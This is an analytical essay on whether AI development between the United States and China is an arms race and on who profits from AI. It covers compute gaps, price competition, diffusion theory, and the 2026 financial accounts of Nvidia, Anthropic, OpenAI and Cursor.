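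Grace compares AI competition to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but sprinting could break the ice, and then they would all fall in. One person decides to sprint anyway because they think they can do it more safely than Bob, who might otherwise sprint.

The argument depends on how much coming second is worth, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first of two countries to build advanced AI gains 100, the second gains 60, and both get nothing in a disaster. If both are careful, each has an even chance of being first and the risk of disaster is 5 percent, so each can expect 76. If one sprints, it is certain to be first, but the risk rises to 30 percent and it can expect only 70, so sprinting is a mistake. Now suppose that coming second is worth nothing. A careful country can then expect only 47.5, while one that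 sprints can still expect 70, so a selfish country sprints.

Grace's conclusion therefore depends on how much danger speed adds and how bad it is to come second. Grace acknowledges this and lists a third factor, how much one side's safety work protects the other. People who say America must race usually think coming second would be terrible and their own engineers can keep AI under control. Someone who believes both can accept all of Grace's reasoning and still want to race.

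*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that companies and governments can race even when it isn't in their interest, so the fact that they are racing doesn't show that they are in an arms race. Chess champions who play chess at an event that gives prizes only for checkers are making a mistake, and their playing doesn't make the event a chess tournament. The title refers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If speed is a mistake, persuading people of the danger may be enough to slow them down, whereas if speed is in each side's interest, an agreement to slow down has to overcome a strong temptation to cheat.

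### The case for calling it an arms race

The best argument on the other side is that a small lead in capability could grow quickly once AI can do AI research. Suppose two countries are six months apart and AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year. The leader is about 1.4 times ahead. If the leader then builds a system that improves itself, and its capability starts to double every month, the leader will be 64 times ahead by the time the follower builds a similar system six months later. The lead is still six months, but in that time the leader may be able to do things that the follower cannot resist.

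Arbel and Tokson reply that this requires growth to stay exponential. Developers have had to keep multiplying computing power to get similar-sized improvements, and even an AI that does research has to wait for chips and electricity. If growth slows, the follower catches up soon after its own system starts to improve itself. They also doubt that the leader could use its advantage to disarm a nuclear power, because many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack.

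People who expect a lasting lead must assume that AI research can speed up without running short of chips or power, that the new methods do not leak, and that the leader can control its own system well enough to use it. If they instead expect the lead to fade, they must assume that at least one of these is false, or that a few months of great superiority would not be enough to do permanent damage. Nobody has yet observed such a process from start to finish, so both sets of assumptions are uncertain.

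Frontier models now also have a clear offensive use. In October 2025 Scharre described the effect of language models on cyberwarfare as still "somewhat limited". Fourteen months later, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a test in which OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network. The institute, part of the British government, had not planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

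The conditions favoured the model because the testers had switched off its safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave it a head start. The result does not show that a member of the public could do the same to a real company, but a government that obtained the model could presumably run it without safeguards too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). There is no longer much doubt that models with this ability have military uses.

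States may also start to treat a rival's AI projects as military threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and go as far as bombing its data centres. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and suggests it could discourage any state from seeking dominance.

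Deterrence by sabotage works only if each state can tell how close its rival is and can stop the rival's project without starting a larger war. The Cold War version was simpler because a nuclear attack is easier to detect than progress inside a data centre. A state might strike too early on bad information, or too late. Arbel and Tokson fear that a threatened country could even choose a nuclear strike over waiting. A credible threat of sabotage would still weaken the case for speed, because a country that pulls ahead becomes the target.

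### The computing gap

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a fleet that outsiders can count. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of data centres partly from satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and will reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028.

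The main cause is chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful. China is much closer to the United States in buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data centres of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of fast memory to ease by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia to widen its lead in computing power per unit of memory.

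These figures understate what Chinese companies can use, because they also rent computing abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The United States can also change the gap by deciding how many chips to sell China, as if Britain had decided how many dreadnoughts to sell Germany during the naval race. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

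A wide gap does not rule out a two-sided race. In 1960 the United States had about 18,600 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 1,600, and the Soviet Union later overtook it. But even a small nuclear arsenal can deter an attack, whereas the usefulness of a small stock of chips depends on the task. Chinese developers have had enough chips to release open-weight models not far behind the best American models. A small stock would be much less useful for running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers at once, which is how a short lead is supposed to become a lasting one.

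This weakens the argument that America must hurry because China might build self-improving AI first. If such AI needs enormous computing power, China is poorly placed to develop it quickly, and the United States has some room to slow down and test its systems. If it needs little, China could be a serious rival, but neither a lead in chips nor a few months gained by skipping safety work would protect America for long. The case for racing is strongest between these extremes, where China has enough computing power to win but not enough to recover from coming second.

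## Who profited from earlier technologies

The profit from having the best AI model depends on how much of the benefit its developer can keep. Innovators have usually kept very little. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had captured about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations over the previous half-century. At first they captured about 7 percent, but their profits then shrank by roughly a fifth each year as others caught up. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices.

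This is an average, so we can infer little from it about any one company. A small share can also be a lot of money. If AI were worth $10 trillion a year to the world, 2.2 percent of that would be $220 billion. But the estimate is a reason to doubt that an important technology must make its inventors rich.

### Six expensive industries

AI requires enormous spending on chips and data centres. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Kapur, a visiting fellow there, compare it with six other industries that needed huge investment: railways, electricity, telecommunications, aviation, cloud computing and chip making. They find that most of the companies that built the infrastructure made thin profits or went bankrupt, while the people and businesses that used it prospered.

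Narayanan and Kapur cite an estimate that capital invested in American railways returned 15 percent a year up to 1860, counting indirect returns, which was enormous for the time. Then capacity caught up with demand, competition cut into profits, and many railway companies failed.

Electricity companies had a similar crash. Kshirsagar writes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that the group of utilities Samuel Insull built in the 1920s collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion, or nearly $50 billion in today's money. The power plants kept running, and manufacturers used cheap electricity to reorganise their factories. The utilities sold them power at regulated rates and got no share of the gains.

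In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable. Narayanan and Kapur say capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, after which prices crashed and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Internet companies that ran their services over the cables profited greatly. Airlines have disappointed investors for eight decades. They typically keep 2 to 4 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, even though cheap flights have helped businesses of all kinds.

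Cloud computing and chip making are the exceptions. Cloud companies made it hard for customers to leave, for example by charging them to move their data out and committing them to minimum spending. Taiwan's TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that a company in an expensive industry can stay very profitable only if it has few competitors or comes to resemble a software company. For decades, sellers of business software have kept at least 75 percent of their revenue after the direct costs of providing the product, a share known as gross margin.

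Six industries are a small sample, and the two exceptions, cloud computing and chips, are the ones most like AI. Both are layers of the AI stack. Someone who expects AI to resemble cloud computing more than railways could look at the same six industries and expect high profits.

Earlier technologies also provide clearer evidence that users benefit than that application firms do. Farmers gained from railways, factory owners from electricity and passengers from air travel. Telecommunications is the only case in which businesses built on the infrastructure became some of the most valuable companies in the world.

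### How competition pushes prices down

Narayanan and Kapur also have a theoretical reason to expect low profits from selling access to models. Suppose two developers offer equally good models, and each spends $2 on chips and electricity to answer a thousand questions. One charges $10. The other charges $9 and takes all the customers, so the first drops its price to $8. Neither can safely stop at $5, because the other would offer $4.90. The price falls until it is close to $2, the cost of answering another thousand questions. At that price each developer can cover its chips and electricity, but it never recovers the billions it spent on training its model.

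In what economists call the Bertrand paradox, two sellers competing on price are enough to remove almost all the profit. This doesn't happen in most industries, because products differ, one seller has lower costs, switching is a nuisance for customers, or the sellers quietly agree not to compete on price. Railways often had no competitor on a particular route.

Narayanan and Kapur think AI models have unusually few of these protections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the frontier, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers compare them. Apple, by contrast, keeps its prices high by advertising qualities that are hard to measure. Developers also learn each other's methods quickly, so they have similar costs. They can all sell to the whole market, and customers can use software that sends their requests to whichever model they prefer. If developers agreed to keep prices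 high, they would struggle to do so because cheaper open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of tasks.

This theory does not work while developers are short of chips. A developer whose chips are all in use has no reason to cut its price, because it could not serve the customers it would gain. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarce computing power to keep developers' margins high. Narayanan and Kapur reply that the shortage is temporary, since companies are building more data centres and finding cheaper ways to run models. The shortage probably will end, but that could take a long time. American railways had good returns for a generation before capacity caught up with demand.

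If margins become thin, investors will have trouble getting their money back. Narayanan and Kapur start from estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years takes profits of $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year. At a 5 percent margin, revenue has to be 20 times as large, or $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

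The result depends heavily on the assumed 5 percent profit margin. Narayanan and Kapur treat this as generous because it is higher than airlines' net margins. But airlines calculate net margin after subtracting the cost of their aircraft, spread over the years they use them. If AI companies did the same, the 5 percent would be what remained after subtracting much of the cost of their equipment. The calculation makes more sense if 5 percent is the margin over running costs alone. If that margin were 50 percent, the revenue needed would fall to between $1.6 trillion and $3.2 trillion a year.

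Other estimates of the shortfall are smaller. The consultancy Bain & Company calculates that by 2030 AI firms will fall $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need. Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, raise this estimate to more than $1.5 trillion because they think AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, whereas companies spread the chips' cost over five or six.

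### When someone else takes the profit

If model developers do not keep the profit, it may go to their customers or to another company in the industry. Teece's theory helps predict who will profit, starting with how easily others can copy an innovation. Coca-Cola has kept its syrup formula secret, but nobody could keep others from using the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving planning problems. When copying is hard, the innovator usually profits. Even a company with no factories or sales staff has time to build or buy what it needs, or it can license the innovation.

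When an innovation is easy to copy, who profits from it depends on complementary assets such as factories and distribution. Some of these are generic, such as the ordinary equipment used to make running shoes. Many factories have that equipment, so its owners have little bargaining power. Other assets are specialised, such as a repair network for one unusual type of engine. If only a few companies own a specialised asset that every seller needs, they can demand most of the profit. Teece thinks that in rare cases they could take all of it.

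EMI's CAT scanner shows how an inventor can lose its market to competitors. The scanner was more complicated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and regular servicing, which EMI was poorly equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had good reputations with hospitals. They could also take the scanner apart and copy its main features. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead in 1978 and was out of the business by the eighth year. In October 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for inventing the scanner, and that same year the failure of its scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover.

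Teece thinks complementary assets matter less while companies are still trying out different designs, but become important once one design has become standard and companies start competing on price. AI developers still release much better models every few months, so the industry may not have reached that stage. Narayanan and Kapur similarly expect profits to look very different once developers no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs.

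Under this theory, therefore, whoever owns something scarce is more likely to profit, and that may be Nvidia rather than an application firm. A firm that only puts a simple interface on another company's model owns nothing scarce, because competitors can copy the interface in weeks.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo reach a similar conclusion in *Three theses on AI value capture*. They describe model developers as stuck between customers who can switch immediately and suppliers who each have a monopoly in their own layer, and they expect the profit to go to the layers above and below. This implies that investors betting on whoever has the best model are making a mistake, even if AI turns out to be as useful as they hope.

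### Regulation and the railways

History would be a weaker guide to AI if regulation, rather than competition, had kept infrastructure companies from getting rich. Kshirsagar, a lawyer who runs Princeton's technology policy clinic, thinks regulation was important. American railways charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who switched to a more valuable crop kept the extra money. An 1887 law began to restrict railway rates, but it took nearly two decades to have much effect. By then seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, and they could presumably have charged much more without the law.

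He does not think regulation was the only cause. Railways could not easily tell which farms were doing well, and running a farm takes different skills from running a railway. Electricity companies similarly knew how much power a factory used but not which of its processes made money.

Regulation cannot explain all the failures. Many railways went bankrupt in the 1870s, before there were effective limits on their rates. US airlines have been free to set their own fares since 1978, and their margins are still thin. Competition probably explains why so many early builders failed, while regulation helps explain why the survivors could not exploit their position once they had few competitors.

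Kshirsagar argues that AI companies do not face the limits that railways did. No regulator sets the price of using a model. Cloud companies can see from customers' usage which applications are succeeding and could build competing ones. Microsoft and Google already sell business software. He adds that an application relies on a model for much of its reasoning, so its maker is "renting cognition", not just a server. In his view, most of the profit would go to the largest cloud companies, with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic as their junior partners.

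His point that AI companies can see and copy their customers' products is stronger than his point about prices. AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes, much as utilities charge by the unit of electricity, so an application firm pays more as it grows, just as a factory does. The seller gets a large share of the gains only if its price stays well above its costs, which again depends on how many good alternatives there are.

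### Moving up the stack

Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to escape thin profits by selling applications and services as well as access to models. ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code are early examples. IBM succeeded with a similar shift, moving into services when computer hardware became less profitable and later selling its personal-computer business to Lenovo. Telecommunications companies spent years trying to do more than carry other companies' data, and mostly failed.

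Applications can be more profitable because they are harder to replace, which economists call lock-in. Suppose a competitor offers an equally good application, with the same running costs, for $100 a month. If switching would cost a customer the equivalent of $30 a month in retraining staff and transferring records, the current supplier can charge up to $130.

An AI application can lock in a company by storing its documents, past conversations and working procedures. Employees may also get used to one product, or forget how to do the work without it. Some people become attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. Customers may also stay because they cannot judge the alternatives. People struggle to tell whether legal or strategic advice was good even after following it, so they tend to rely on a supplier they already trust.

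Narayanan and Kapur think lock-in could be strongest if companies start to use AI agents as digital workers. They suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first major product designed to work this way. An agent that works with every team in a company would pick up knowledge that nobody has written down, and the company might find the agent almost impossible to replace. The developer could then charge for it out of the company's wage budget, which is much larger than its software budget. Narayanan and Kapur expect many companies to resist for these reasons.

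Developers also face strong competitors in applications. Much of the data they would need is in systems run by Salesforce, Workday and SAP. Microsoft and Google can include AI in software that businesses already pay for, so it looks free. Before they sign, large customers may insist on being able to take their data elsewhere. Developers would like to charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint their AI resolves, but this is easy to abuse. A customer could put several complaints into one request, and a developer could close requests without solving the problem.

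Competition for new customers would also reduce the profit from lock-in. If a locked-in customer is worth $1,000, developers will offer large discounts to sign one up, which gives the customer part of the $1,000 in advance. Some developers already sell subscriptions for less than the cost of the computing that subscribers use.

If developers succeed, they could still earn substantial profits even if most of the profit is in applications. Lock-in would also make it more valuable to be early. A developer that signs up a bank this year might keep it for ten years, even if a competitor has a better model next year. The advantage would come from reaching customers first rather than from having the best model.

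A large enough jump in capability could also end the price competition, since a company whose model has no close rival does not have to match anyone's price. Narayanan and Kapur consider this highly implausible and promise to explain why in a longer paper. For now they say that many investors and policymakers would not be comfortable betting on it. That is a good reason to plan for no such jump, but it does not show that one will not happen. The history of railways cannot settle the question either, because AI might help design better AI, whereas railways could not design better railways.

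Smaller leads can be profitable too. A developer whose model is clearly better for six months can charge more during that time. If it does this repeatedly, it may earn enough to pay for each new model without a lasting lead. The theory of identical products fits best if the models are interchangeable for the tasks that customers pay most for.

### How countries gained from new technologies

A country can benefit from a technology even if its own companies make little money from it. If competition keeps AI cheap, a factory in Germany or China can use it for about the same price as one in America. Inventing AI would then give a country little advantage, and the countries that used it best would gain the most.

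In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that rose to power were those that spread general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies. Many historians have instead credited a lead in the most innovative industries of the time. Spreading a general-purpose technology takes decades, because companies have to change how they work and many people have to learn new skills.

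One of his cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in the chemical industry, and British engineers had pioneered many of the machine tools that cut metal accurately, but the United States used machine tools more widely. Gun makers adopted them to produce interchangeable parts, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Methods could spread easily from one industry to another because American technical schools trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and professional associations agreed on standard sizes for parts.

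Ding also studies Japan, which many people in the 1980s expected to overtake the United States because of its lead in consumer electronics and memory chips. He argues that Japan failed to do so partly because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

These cases make it hard to believe that inventing a technology is enough, but they are weaker evidence that diffusion was the main cause. The United States also had a large population and plenty of land, coal and oil. Countries that were already growing quickly may also have found it easier to buy new machines. There have been only a few industrial revolutions to compare.

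In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding applies the theory to AI. He thinks American national-security officials are preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when they should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon". If he is right, a few months' lead in models matters much less than many politicians think and doesn't justify skipping safety tests.

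The theory also suggests that keeping technology from rivals has limited value. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) cites Ding's example of Britain, which tried to stop engineers who understood steam power from emigrating and largely failed. Advanced chips may be easier to control than engineers, since few companies can make them, but keeping chips from China does not help American hospitals or factories use AI.

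### Adoption in the United States and China

Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes the United States as the world leader in AI innovation but only 21st in adoption. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 17.8 percent worldwide.

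THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports an earlier round of Microsoft's data, in which the same measure was 26.3 percent for the United States and 15.4 percent for China. Singapore had reached 58.6 percent and Norway 45.3 percent, although American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. A country does not have to build frontier models to have many people using them.

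Microsoft bases its estimates on activity from more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts them for people who use other devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the data cover parts of China poorly, so the Chinese figure is especially uncertain. The measure also counts someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who uses AI all day, and leaves out AI built into factory robots or power grids.

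This may be why people disagree so much about which country is ahead. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China "may already be years ahead" in deployment, citing manufacturing, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee almost the opposite, that China looked much weaker when judged by its capacity to spread technologies than by its innovations. China could have changed since 2023, but it could also be ahead in ports and factories and behind in offices. Ding's theory is about technologies that spread through the whole economy, so success in a few industries would not be enough.

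In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for its "AI Plus" programme. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The government is aiming for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices with built-in AI by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 it wants China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

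These targets show that Chinese leaders care about diffusion, but the targets are a poor measure of success. If a new phone with an AI assistant counts as adoption, China could reach 90 percent while its companies work much as before. Faster productivity growth in industries that do not make AI would be a better sign, though it would take longer to appear and could have other causes.

Countries also compete to have others use their models. Masoud cites RAND research finding that Chinese models' share of global use rose from about 3 percent to 13 percent after DeepSeek released R1, and that it rose most in developing countries and countries closer to China. Those countries may come to depend on Chinese technology, but the economic gains go mostly to the people using it, especially when the model is free to download.

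### Where the comparison with electricity may fail

Electricity is a popular comparison for AI because its benefits took so long to arrive. Steam-powered factories had to arrange their machines around belts driven by a central engine. Separate electric motors let owners put machines wherever the work required, but that meant redesigning the factory and retraining workers. Productivity rose substantially only decades after the invention of the dynamo, which generates electric current.

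AI may spread faster than electricity did, since people can use it on computers and phones they already own, while electricity required wiring homes first. In early 2026, 17.8 percent of working-age people used AI. But opening a chatbot, like buying an electric lamp, is a small step. Most companies still have to change how they work, as factories did when they were redesigned for electricity, and it isn't clear that companies will change much faster than those factories did.

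AI chips also have shorter useful lives than power plants. Power plants from the 1920s and 1930s lasted 40 to 50 years, so factories kept benefiting from them long after the original investors had lost their money. Kshirsagar thinks a two-year-old AI chip would be almost worthless after a crash because the largest companies would already have better ones. This may be too pessimistic, since an old chip can still run a useful model. He also accepts that open-weight models could remain useful after a crash. But a crash in AI might leave much less behind than the failure of the electricity companies did.

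A model developer can also keep its most capable model for its own use, whereas no power company could keep the best electricity for itself, because electricity from one plant is as good as electricity from another. A government can also forbid the developer to sell that model abroad. In either case, a country that relies on foreign models might be unable to adopt the best AI, however well trained its workers are. Open-weight models reduce this risk only while they stay close to the frontier.

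AI might also help with its own adoption. People had to work out how to rearrange factories around electric motors, but a capable enough AI system could redesign a company's procedures and write the software to connect its old systems. The country with the best models might then be the fastest to put AI to use. Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it would matter less, and a lead in AI models would be worth more than a lead in inventing earlier technologies was.

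## What company accounts and prices show

Nvidia, which sells chips, currently makes the largest profits in AI. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of its revenue, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Anthropic, which now has more revenue than OpenAI, took in $17 billion in the quarter to September and made an operating loss.

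### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent, about the same as a business software company's, although Nvidia sells a physical product. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarises the company's filing. It has also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. If demand for chips fell, Nvidia would probably still owe much of that money.

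Slightly more than half of the data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from the companies that run the largest data centres. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is roughly $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported the same month that this spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

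The buyer and seller of a chip record the sale over different periods. If a cloud company pays $30,000 for a chip it expects to use for five years, Nvidia records $30,000 of revenue at once, while the cloud company records a cost of $6,000 a year. Nvidia's current profit therefore depends on what its customers expect to earn later, and it would be just as high if those expectations were wrong.

Cloud companies also earn money from model developers by renting out computing and by running marketplaces where businesses can buy a developer's models along with other cloud services. These marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Some cloud companies also own shares in developers while selling models that compete with those developers' models.

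### Anthropic's accounts

In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company has to file before it sells shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operating loss was $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that the operating loss leaves out. The charge arose because Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

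Running models for customers is very profitable for Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that doing so cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half, which gives a gross margin of 85 percent. Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, seems fair. Customers were paying nearly seven times the cost of running the models, and they would have been paying little more than that cost if competition had already cut prices as far as Narayanan and Kapur expect.

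The margin is a little high because Anthropic counts the fees it pays to cloud marketplaces as a separate expense. Those fees were about 16 percent of marketplace sales in 2025. At the same rate, they would have been almost 8 percent of all revenue in the first half of 2026, and including them would have lowered the margin to about 77 percent.

Most of what remains goes toward developing the next model. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the second quarter Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion in revenue on all computing, including training. After salaries and other costs, its operating profit was $974 million, or 8 percent of revenue.

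As long as rivals keep improving their models, Anthropic's spending on training is closer to a running cost, like a newspaper's spending on reporting, than to an investment it will eventually stop making. Lorica points out that models less than about six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company is already extremely profitable if training is excluded, but if it stopped training new models, it would presumably have high margins for a few months and then start losing customers.

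Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus in November. Revenue grew 47 percent from the previous quarter, down from 144 percent growth in the second quarter, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss (quoted in Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The first was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The second was $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing reserved years ahead.

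To avoid renting at those prices, Anthropic has signed long contracts. It has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

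Its customers have committed to far less. In June they had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than three months' revenue. Kahn notes that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so losing even one could hurt the company.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is still a private company, so most of its figures come from leaks. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and Anthropic's at 1.7 times that. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, so it was spending more than $2 for every $1 of revenue.

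OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It reportedly has $130 billion, so it is not about to run out. But its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its plan. Annualised revenue extends sales over a recent period to a full year. OpenAI will not say exactly how it calculates this, so audited revenue would be more reliable.

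Companies that sell access to frontier models can differ greatly in their finances. Anthropic roughly breaks even, while OpenAI loses more than its entire revenue. Their different customers probably explain part of the gap. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by usage. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users, but it also serves many people who pay nothing, and advertising brings in only about 6 percent of its revenue.

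### Application firms and Cursor

Most application firms are private and publish no accounts, so there are few comparable figures for them. Venture investors sometimes offer charts that divide the industry's profits by layer, but these are weak evidence because the investors often own shares in the companies they describe and gain if those companies' valuations rise. Anthropic's accounts do not cleanly separate models from applications, because it sells both access to its models and applications such as Claude Code.

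Cursor, which makes a programming tool, first relied on models from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell competing tools. A supplier that competes with its customer can charge that customer more or keep its best model for itself. Cursor later trained its own coding model, starting from the open-weight Kimi K2.5. In June 2026 SpaceX bought the company for a reported $60 billion.

An example with invented numbers shows why an application firm would want its own model. Suppose a programmer pays the firm $100 a month, and the firm spends $70 of that on a supplier's model. If an adapted open-weight model can handle half of the requests at a fifth of the cost, the firm's model bill falls to $42, and it keeps $58 instead of $30. The firm can also ask for a discount, because the supplier knows the firm could move more requests to its own model.

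But Cursor still wanted access to other companies' models. Huxiu reports that OpenAI decided to stop supplying it, then reversed that decision as part of an effort to catch up with Anthropic among business customers. So the threat of being cut off was real, but OpenAI would have lost sales by carrying it out when it badly needed them. A model developer with more demand than it could serve might have gone ahead.

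The $60 billion price for Cursor is evidence that an application firm can be worth a lot without having built a frontier model from scratch, though it was only about 6 percent of investors' valuation of Anthropic in May. The price is not a measure of Cursor's profit. SpaceX already had enormous data centres and rents computing to Anthropic, so it may have been willing to pay more for Cursor's customers than an ordinary investor would. Cursor became part of a company that owns the layers below it, so it is a poor example of an independent application firm keeping the profit.

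### Whether models are becoming interchangeable

Open-weight models are the obvious substitutes for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale to the public. In October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

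The difference between these estimates matters for some customers. A model that is three months or even a year old may be good enough for routine office work, but perhaps not for a bank defending itself against hackers who use the newest model. General benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models if developers train the models with those benchmarks in mind. Open-weight models still cost money to use, since somebody has to run them on expensive chips.

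Closed models also compete with each other on price. The testing company Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Neon did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. Forlini reports that Neon has gained market share since. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. That is modest, since its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion over the quarter.

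AI companies often quote prices per token, which is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. According to figures from Vercel, a cloud platform whose customers can choose among many companies' models, the number of OpenAI tokens those customers used nearly doubled from June to July 2026, but the value of those tokens at published prices grew by only about 15 percent (Peterson, 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). The average price of an OpenAI token on the platform therefore fell by about 40 percent in a month.

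OpenAI may have cut its prices by much less than that. If customers moved from an expensive OpenAI model to a cheaper one, the average would fall even if every price stayed the same. A fair test would track the price of a given level of quality over time. The comparison between Neon and Fable also holds quality fixed, but only at a single moment.

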